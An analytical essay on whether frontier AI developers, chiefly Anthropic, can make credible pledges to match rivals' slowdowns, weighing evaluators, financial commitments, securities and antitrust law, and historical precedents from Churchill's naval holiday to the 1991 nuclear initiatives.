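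Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors can order a bank to change and the bank cannot send them away, whereas a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can usually end the arrangement. The company could make evaluators harder to ignore by signing a fixed-term contract that lets them publish their findings without its approval and requires them to announce it if the company cuts off their access. In the formula above, evaluators increase q, but this does little good if F is close to zero.

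Evaluators could also solve part of the secrecy problem. A rival needs to know whether a developer has stayed below its limit, but not how it trains its models. An evaluator could report each month whether the developer has complied and keep everything else confidential.

### Money and hardware

A developer could deposit money that it would lose if it were caught breaking its pledge. Suppose that breaking the pledge would earn it $5 billion and that an auditor has an even chance of catching it. A deposit of more than $10 billion, payable to a charity if the auditor reports a breach, would remove the incentive to break the pledge. No frontier developer is known to have offered such a deposit.

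A developer could also limit its own hardware by signing contracts that cap the compute its cloud providers supply, or by buying chips that can't work together in very large groups. These steps would be convincing because they would be slow to undo. But a company that capped its installed compute might be unable to respond if its rival raced, so it would probably want a contract that let it order more once an outside judge confirmed that the rival was racing.

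Anthropic's actual contracts push in the other direction. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The SpaceXAI payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Three months of payments at that rate would equal about 55% of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz reports. He puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

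A company that has promised to pay for chips saves little by leaving them idle. Under a cap on training or research, it could still use them to serve customers. But customers tend to want the best model available, so a long pause could leave Anthropic with large bills and falling sales. Its chip contracts therefore give it a strong reason to keep growing.

Some of the steps Anthropic announced in November are hard to interpret as signals. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic could move the staff back. The security work is a real expense, but a company that intended to race would also want to stop others from stealing its models.

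### The six-week delay as a test

The delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is the most closely watched case of a frontier developer slowing down, so it gives some idea of what outsiders can learn from a slowdown. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus of 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the run to protect the model's weights from theft, and warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

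Tech Trenches treats this as the delay Amodei announced in his 30 November essay. This is reasonable, since six weeks is more than a month and both accounts mention the security of the weights. But the essay also gives alignment as a reason, and Anthropic might have extended an earlier delay or begun another.

Only Anthropic has given the dates. Its embedded evaluators could presumably confirm them if the company let them see its plans and the state of its clusters. A cloud provider might also notice when a very large job began, though its contract would probably forbid it from telling anyone. One of Anthropic's providers, SpaceXAI, is also a competitor.

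Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, except that any alarm was too small to outweigh the other influences on the price. Tech Trenches, which is generally hostile to Anthropic, notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy. If the prospectus had already disclosed the same delay, investors also had little new to react to.

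Critics infer that the delay required little sacrifice. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic called it a risk when selling shares and called it leadership afterwards, while its products kept appearing on schedule. It also contrasts the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company that lobbies for a strict law is offering to be bound by it, so a weaker private draft counts against the public offer. An Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise the part of the draft that overrode state laws.

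Amodei argues that the delay is substantial because US companies trail each other so closely, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done this and sometimes not, and that at other times circumstances left it no choice.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Delaying the start of a training run by six weeks may well have hurt Anthropic, and it would be odd for the company to invent the delay in a document that exposes it to lawsuits. But the delay is a weak signal to OpenAI or Google, which can't observe it directly or tell how much it hurt Anthropic. They also know that Anthropic can end it at any time, since Amodei presents all the voluntary steps as experiments, according to Diario TI.

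### Investors and directors

Selling shares to the public gives a company new reasons to be truthful and to hurry. Under US securities law, buyers in the offering can claim damages for a materially false statement in the prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. For later statements, such as an essay by the chief executive, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

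Investors can sue much more easily over false statements about the present than over predictions. If Anthropic said it had not started a training run when it had, and its shares fell once the truth came out, investors might have a good case. They would probably have no case if it said it expected to slow down when others did and then changed its mind. Courts also tend to dismiss general statements about a company's values as too vague for investors to rely on. A matching pledge therefore gains some legal force if the company regularly reports figures, such as the size of its largest training run each quarter. Even then, a court would award money to shareholders rather than order the company to slow down.

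Investors may also push for speed. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School as saying that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it will not act alone to pace frontier development, except by letting evaluators in.

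Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act for its shareholders, although judges rarely second-guess their judgment of what is good for the business in the long run. They could defend a modest slowdown as a way to avoid accidents, lawsuits or harsh regulation. It would be harder to defend giving up the company's position permanently for the good of the world.

Anthropic's directors have more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic has also warned investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, so investors would have little basis for claiming that a slowdown surprised them.

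Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors strike this balance if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $106.45 a share, about 18,800 shares would be enough. But a court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made, so a shareholder suing to end a pause or to force one would probably lose. Members of the public have no right to sue, even though they are supposed to benefit.

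### When restraint looks like a cartel

Two companies that want to bind each other normally sign a contract, but for AI developers that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal without examining their effects, including bare agreements between competitors to restrict output. If a court treated an agreement on the pace of AI development this way, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. If the agreement was part of a legitimate joint project, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

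In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An argument that competition between AI developers is dangerous sounds uncomfortably similar to the society's.

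Holland & Knight suggests that companies would be safer investing jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. A federal law on cooperative research offers partial protection, but a promise to do less research is hard to present as a research project. Admitting evaluators, by contrast, requires no coordination with competitors.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company does not violate it by watching its rivals and independently deciding to do the same. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of film distributors that had all refused to supply new films to the same suburban cinema, because their similar behaviour did not prove an agreement. The rule is also practical, since every company has to take account of its competitors and a judge could not sensibly order one to ignore them.

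A developer that adopts a matching cap alone and applies it using public evidence should therefore be in a fairly strong legal position. But courts can infer an unwritten agreement from parallel behaviour plus other evidence, such as private meetings or conduct that would have harmed each company unless the others did the same. Slowing down to match rivals would often harm a developer that did it alone. If a developer announces that it would be foolish to slow down alone, and then slows down at the same time as its rivals, its announcement can be used as some of the evidence of an agreement.

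Announcing the pledge could expose a developer to antitrust action even if no rival responds. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two large US publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a public call that the company would stop trying to win customers from its competitor and would raise its minimum price. He added that Valassis would watch for the competitor's response and resume the price war if the competitor kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this was an invitation to collude, which the agency can pursue as an unfair method of competition without showing that anyone accepted. Valassis settled in 2006.

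That announcement has nearly the same structure as a matching pledge, with an offer of restraint, a way of checking the reply and a threat to resume. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's theory. An AI developer would also have better reasons for speaking publicly than Valassis had, because governments, customers and the public all have an interest in its safety policy. But the details that make a pledge effective, such as the margin, the named rival and the promised response, are the ones most likely to worry a competition lawyer. A developer would reduce the risk by tying its limit to a public index instead of a named competitor and by explaining why the limit makes sense for it alone, though that explanation may not be true.

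US law lets competitors jointly ask the government to restrict them all, even when the result would limit competition. That may be one reason developers' boldest proposals are requests for legislation. Amodei has suggested that the government could also mediate between companies or waive antitrust rules.

### Promises by states

A state does not have to worry about antitrust law, but no higher court can enforce its promises. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. Unlike a matching cap, this promise limits how a state uses AI rather than how much it builds, but the difficulties are much the same.

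AI might change the balance of power so much that today's penalties for breaking a pledge stop mattering. A government that breaks its word normally damages its reputation with other states, which can then refuse to cooperate with it. That threat has little force against a government that no longer needs their cooperation. Voters may not punish it either, particularly if breaking a promise to a foreign adversary seems to benefit the country. An aggressive government could therefore hide its aims by acting with restraint for years, then stop once it was far enough ahead.

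The second difficulty is that intentions change. A new government may want different things from the last one, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Companies have this problem too, since the people who made a pledge can leave or decide that it no longer makes sense, as Anthropic's leaders did in February 2026.

Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs are unlikely to distinguish a restrained state from a patient aggressor. They see more promise in penalties that change a state's incentives and in "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden action very difficult or impossible. But the strongest versions depend on technology that does not exist yet.

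They are more optimistic about less extreme cases. If an adversary doubts that AI will ever give anyone decisive power, or expects to catch up in a few years, a modest increase in its confidence in the promise could be enough to prevent a war, and the promise would only have to last until the situation changed. Similarly, a matching pledge that could not survive a contest for permanent dominance might still hold while a lead is worth only a few months of sales.

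### What an outsider could enforce

California's SB 53 is the most direct way to make a pledge legally binding, because it requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company could put a matching cap in its framework, and the state's attorney general could then seek a penalty if it broke the cap. According to Gallagher, Anthropic has instead published a thinner document to satisfy the law and kept its detailed policy voluntary. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic will spend $3.1 billion a month on SpaceXAI's compute, or $1 million about every 14 minutes.

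| Part of the pledge | Who could enforce it | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Reported facts, such as compute used or the date a run began | Investors and the securities regulator | Damages or fines if a false statement was important to investors |
| The cap itself, if it is in the company's SB 53 framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Access for evaluators | The evaluators, if they have a contract | Continued access or compensation, depending on its terms |
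| A limit on installed compute | A cloud provider or trustee that has agreed to apply it | Refusal to supply more, or loss of a deposit |
| The estimate of the rival's level | Nobody, unless the company appoints an outside judge | Whatever powers the company gave the judge |
| A promise not to weaken or withdraw the pledge | Usually nobody | Nothing beyond criticism |

A company can change its published framework too, so even the second row protects the cap only until the next revision. If a breach led to an accident, the victims could cite the broken pledge as evidence that the company was careless, but only after the harm was done.

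The rival has the greatest interest in enforcing the pledge but probably the weakest claim. It gave nothing in exchange, so there is no contract, and even with one it would be asking a court to make a competitor produce less. In practice, the rival can only respond by no longer limiting its own compute or capability.

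## Earlier matching pledges: warships, nuclear tests and warheads

Governments have usually had to rely on the same threat to enforce their promises to each other, because no court could do so. Four earlier cases of matching are well documented: British battleships before 1914, nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, the production of bomb material in 1964, and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992.

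### Battleships before 1914

Britain's two-power standard, adopted in 1889, required its navy to be at least as strong as the next two combined. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the navy, replaced this policy in a speech to Parliament on 18 March 1912 (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, 1912). He explained that it had made sense when the next two navies were those of France and Russia, which might have fought Britain together. By 1912 the main danger was Germany alone.

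Churchill's new minimum was a 60% lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the newest and most powerful battleships. German law provided for two new dreadnoughts a year for the next six years. If Germany added to that number, Britain would build two ships for each extra German one.

| German dreadnoughts over six years | British dreadnoughts | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (existing law) | 21 | 1.75 |
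| 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

Under Churchill's pledge, the more warships Germany built, the further it would fall behind Britain. In Richardson's equations, such a strong reaction is a cause of arms races, but Churchill hoped that announcing it in advance would discourage Germany from building.

Churchill also promised that Britain would, within limits, follow any German reduction. He expected Germany to start three ships in 1913 and Britain five. If Germany started none, Britain would start none, and Germany would save £6 million to £7 million. He said that this "holiday" required no negotiation and would leave both countries free to do as they liked.

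Britain could wait for Germany to move first, because a battleship took more than two years to build and was hard to hide. Germany also fixed its programme by law years ahead. Papers Past's *Increased Number of Battleships Imperative* reports that in July 1912 Churchill told Parliament that Germany planned to have 41 battleships in 1920. In 1909, however, the British feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of its law, and Parliament paid for eight dreadnoughts in one year, but the extra German ships never appeared.

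Politicians also disagreed about what to count. In June 1912 an MP pointed out that Britain had provided for 30 armoured ships over seven years and Germany for 24, a lead of only 25%. Churchill replied that the MP had left out a battle cruiser and the Australian ships, but accepted the other figures (Hansard, 1912). The following February Churchill confirmed that Britain would have a 60% lead in completed dreadnoughts by the end of March. Both men could have been right, since the MP was counting ships ordered and Churchill was counting ships finished.

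The German government had decided to expand its fleet before Churchill spoke, and it went ahead four days later. In July Churchill asked Parliament for more money, citing the new German law as the direct cause (Hansard, *Additional Number of Men and Boys*). Britain therefore carried out the part of its pledge that covered increases.

The offer to match reductions never came into use. When Churchill renewed it in 1913, some German newspapers suspected that he wanted to give British shipyards time to catch up with late orders. German yards were short of work and would have to close, according to the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913). Papers Past's *Britain and Germany* reports that the German chancellor called the offer a great step forward but said he would wait for concrete proposals. The International Churchill Society (2015) says that Germany's rulers and many British politicians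 opposed the naval holiday, although the German ambassador in London reported that Churchill was sincere.

Germany had a good reason to dislike the terms. Naval strategists commonly believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. A British lead of 60% would have left Germany with 62.5% as many dreadnoughts as Britain, slightly below that threshold. A follower has little reason to accept a rule that preserves the leader's lead, and Chinese developers might object for the same reason if a US company offered to slow down while staying six months ahead.

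In March 1913 Churchill told Parliament that the British and German governments now agreed in practice on the relative size of their navies for the next few years. The Spectator reports that he called this "an independent coincidence of opinion" and not a bargain. His pledge may have contributed to it, but Germany was about to pay for a very large expansion of its army, which could explain its naval restraint equally well. War began the next year, before anyone could see whether the ratio would last.

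### The pause in nuclear testing

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked others to do the same. It had finished its largest series of tests only days before, according to a history archived by the human rights group ICAAD. The United States and Britain went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

In August President Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain made a similar offer, and the US and Britain both stopped on 31 October after a last-minute series of US tests. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* describes the main condition as no Soviet explosion that Western monitors could detect. This was a matching cap of zero tests, with no margin. Schelling thought a tacit limit needed to be simple, as zero is, and he used this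 pause as an example in 1960.

Within days, the Soviet Union broke the condition for the American pause in nuclear testing. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, announced on 7 November that Soviet tests had continued after the talks opened. The United States still did not resume testing, and the Soviet Union then stopped too. If the United States had followed strict tit-for-tat, it would have resumed testing, and the pause might have ended in its first week.

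In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their pledges not to test to the end of the year. Time reported that the Soviet Union said it would not test until somebody else did. At the end of December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any tests beforehand. He said weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The other three countries did not test for another year and a half.

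On 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested a weapon the next day, and in October it exploded two bombs that ICAAD's chronology puts at about 30 and 50 megatons. Soviet scientists must have prepared for such a large series during the pause, but Western instruments could detect only explosions, not these preparations.

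President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. The United States didn't test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion* (1962). It had known about the Soviet tests almost at once but needed nearly eight months to respond with atmospheric tests of its own. A developer that stopped its large training runs and let its preparations lapse could face a similar delay.

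The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the pause to pressure on both sides to resume testing. In the United States, some of it came from people who wanted to test small battlefield weapons. The treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

### Bomb material in 1964

On 20 April 1964 President Johnson announced a cut in the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. Together with earlier cuts, it would reduce US production of plutonium by 20% and of enriched uranium by 40%, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet Union made its own announcement the same day.

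The two leaders had arranged this through private messages. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors. He also promised to produce less enriched uranium, but would not yet say how much less, because he wanted to match NATO's total output and did not know France's plans. He called the method "mutual example" and suggested using it to withdraw troops from Germany, but acknowledged that cutting production was not disarmament.

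Britain made no new pledge. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain had cut production before anyone else and was making only what its own forces needed (Hansard, 1964).

Nobody could say whether these contributions matched, because one country gave percentages, another named two unfinished reactors and the third pointed to past cuts. Cancelling an unfinished reactor does not reduce current production. An early US draft had proposed inspecting some closed plants, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, but the announcements did not provide for inspections. Realtime1960s' *LBJ Addresses AP Luncheon in New York* (1964) pointed out that nobody knew how the Soviet promise would affect total output, even if Moscow kept it.

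The promises also only limited how fast stocks grew. A country that cuts production by 20% still makes as much in five years as it used to make in four. Likewise, if a developer buys chips more slowly, its installed compute still rises.

China, which tested its first bomb that October, said that the United States had deceived the Soviet Union. *We can't go on the way we are* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes how later US presidents repeatedly tried and failed to negotiate a treaty ending production altogether.

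### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from surface ships and attack submarines. Bidgood and Revill (2026) note in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that he meant to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but invited it to take similar steps. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced very similar measures. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, announced more cuts in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

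Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit these pledges with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. NTI, a nuclear security group, estimates that perhaps 17,000 were withdrawn from service. The estimates differ this much partly because the presidents promised to remove shares of their stocks without publishing the totals. Russia says it has eliminated 75% of the Soviet weapons, which would leave 5,500 if there were 22,000 in 1991, as one unofficial estimate has it, or 3,750 if there were 15,000.

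The two governments also understood one of the main terms differently. Both had promised to move some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons. The Russians took it to mean any site run by the department in charge of nuclear warheads, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the head of that department said Russia could put the weapons back on ships if necessary.

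Neither side allowed inspections. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through a NATO–Russia council, but the exchanges ended in 1999 after the war in Kosovo. Both sides missed their deadlines, mainly because dismantling warheads was slow and expensive. The United States finished in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by the initiatives, which it described as a goodwill gesture. Sokov and Potter think Russia still completed the promised cuts two or three years later. In 2018 Russia said that the initiatives remained fully relevant.

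Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with verification, which might have settled some of these disputes. The United States wasn't ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

### The cases compared

| Case | What rivals could see | Reward for breaking out | Parties | How easily a party could reverse | Political relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1912–14 | Building laws and ships, though they disputed the count | Potentially large, but it took years | Two main rivals | Hard to cancel a ship once ordered | Tense, better by 1913 |
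| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Most explosions, but not preparations | Better weapons, but no decisive advantage | Three, with France outside | Easy after some months of preparation | Mixed, then a crisis over Berlin |
| Bomb material, 1964 | Announcements, but little of the Soviet output | Small compared with existing stocks | Three, with France and China outside | Possible by reopening or building plants | Improving |
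| Tactical weapons, 1991–92 | Some withdrawals, but not totals | Small, as both kept long-range weapons | Two | Easy for stored warheads, hard for dismantled ones | Very good, then worse |

Britain could see the German fleet better than Bush could see Soviet warheads, but only Bush's offer led to large cuts, so visibility alone does not explain the results. Countries held back most readily when they had little to gain from abandoning restraint. None of these governments faced a rival that could win everything by getting a few months ahead.

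### Surplus weapons and better relations

Perhaps the rivals held back because they no longer wanted the weapons. Bush had a large budget deficit and hoped to save money. His navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and his national security adviser thought one of the cancelled weapons was "a terrible program". A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles. After a failed coup in August, both governments also worried about losing control of Soviet warheads, and the Soviet army had begun moving them out of most of the outlying republics before Bush spoke.

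The United States and the Soviet Union also had a surplus in 1964, when Johnson said they already had explosive power equal to ten tons of TNT for every person on earth. *Following START*, by Fuhrmann and Early, instead attributes the 1991 pledges to Bush's personal willingness to take risks.

Reciprocity probably still affected what Gorbachev cut and when. His list closely resembled Bush's and came within days of it. One of his advisers recorded that senior officials doubted the US offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to respond. They seem unlikely to have agreed to the same cuts that week if Bush had said nothing.

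Good relations don't seem to be enough either. Relations were improving in 1985, when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. During his 19-month pause, the United States carried out more than 20 tests. It was modernising its weapons, and President Reagan said the Soviet Union had already finished its own tests. Reagan's officials also remembered 1961 and were determined not "to be taken in again". Bidgood and Revill suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation.

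The method that worked in 1991 failed in 2013, when President Obama proposed that the United States and Russia cut their long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. Russia refused to discuss the cut unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

The test moratorium is the best evidence that reciprocity can work by itself. It lasted almost three years, although both sides were still interested in testing and relations were often poor. But both had just completed a series of tests, so they may have given up little at first by stopping.

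These four cases are useful for identifying what made restraint easier and asking whether the same conditions apply to AI developers. They can't show how often matching succeeds, because there are so few of them, all involve states, and three involve the same two superpowers. Historians are also more likely to write about offers that produced results than about offers that rivals ignored.

### Conditions for compute

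Installed compute has some of the advantages of battleships for a matching pledge, because a rival can see a large data centre being built and order chips of its own. But a data centre, unlike a battleship, may have several users and no obvious purpose. An outsider looking at a data centre is closer to Johnson's position in 1964, when he knew that the Soviet plants existed but could not check what they produced.

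Bush and Gorbachev saved money by giving up weapons they no longer needed. AI developers have no such surplus, because they can sell most of the compute they have. Anthropic must also pay for the chips it has contracted whether or not it uses them. The developers' position is more like that of the German shipyards, which faced closure if building stopped.

A cap on training compute would work more like the test moratorium. A developer can stop its largest training runs but keep its chips and staff ready, as both superpowers kept their weapons laboratories working. This readiness lets it respond quickly if a rival exceeds the cap, but also makes it easier to exceed the cap first. Rivals have no equivalent of a seismograph to detect when a large training run begins.

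The Soviet Union gave up very little by pausing nuclear tests just after its largest test series. A developer that has just finished a large training run can also give up very little by pausing, so its rivals should ask when it would otherwise have started the next one.

More parties are competing in AI than in these earlier cases. The nuclear test moratorium survived France's first tests because France was far behind, but the best Chinese AI developers are only months behind US ones. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before announcing his nuclear cuts. Competing companies can't safely do the same, because a private call about slowing down could look like collusion, but governments could make such calls on their behalf.

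### Conditions for capability

Capability meets fewer of the conditions. An unreleased model is at least as hard for rivals to assess as a warhead in storage. The terms are also open to interpretation. Two companies that promised not to use their newest models for "capabilities research" might sincerely disagree about what that covers, as the Americans and Russians did about "central storage".

A developer also cannot count on its older models to protect it if a rival pulls ahead. The nuclear powers could stop testing or withdraw some weapons because they kept enough others to deter an attack. Churchill accepted a lead of only 60% because Britain had many older battleships, and he argued that Britain's lead would be even greater if every dreadnought in the world sank. If fast recursive self-improvement made a new model decisive, an eight-month wait like the one in 1961–62 could be fatal to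 the slower side.

A developer also cannot dismantle a capability as a state can dismantle a warhead. It can delete a model, but its researchers will still know how to build another. A cap is therefore most useful before the next advance, when the developer has less to give up and its rivals have less catching up to do.

Visibility is the condition developers could most easily change. If evaluators inside each company reported a comparable score for every new model within days of training, rivals would learn of an advance almost as quickly as Western monitors learned of a Soviet test. Reporting only a score would also ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Developers would still need time to respond, as Kennedy did in 1961.
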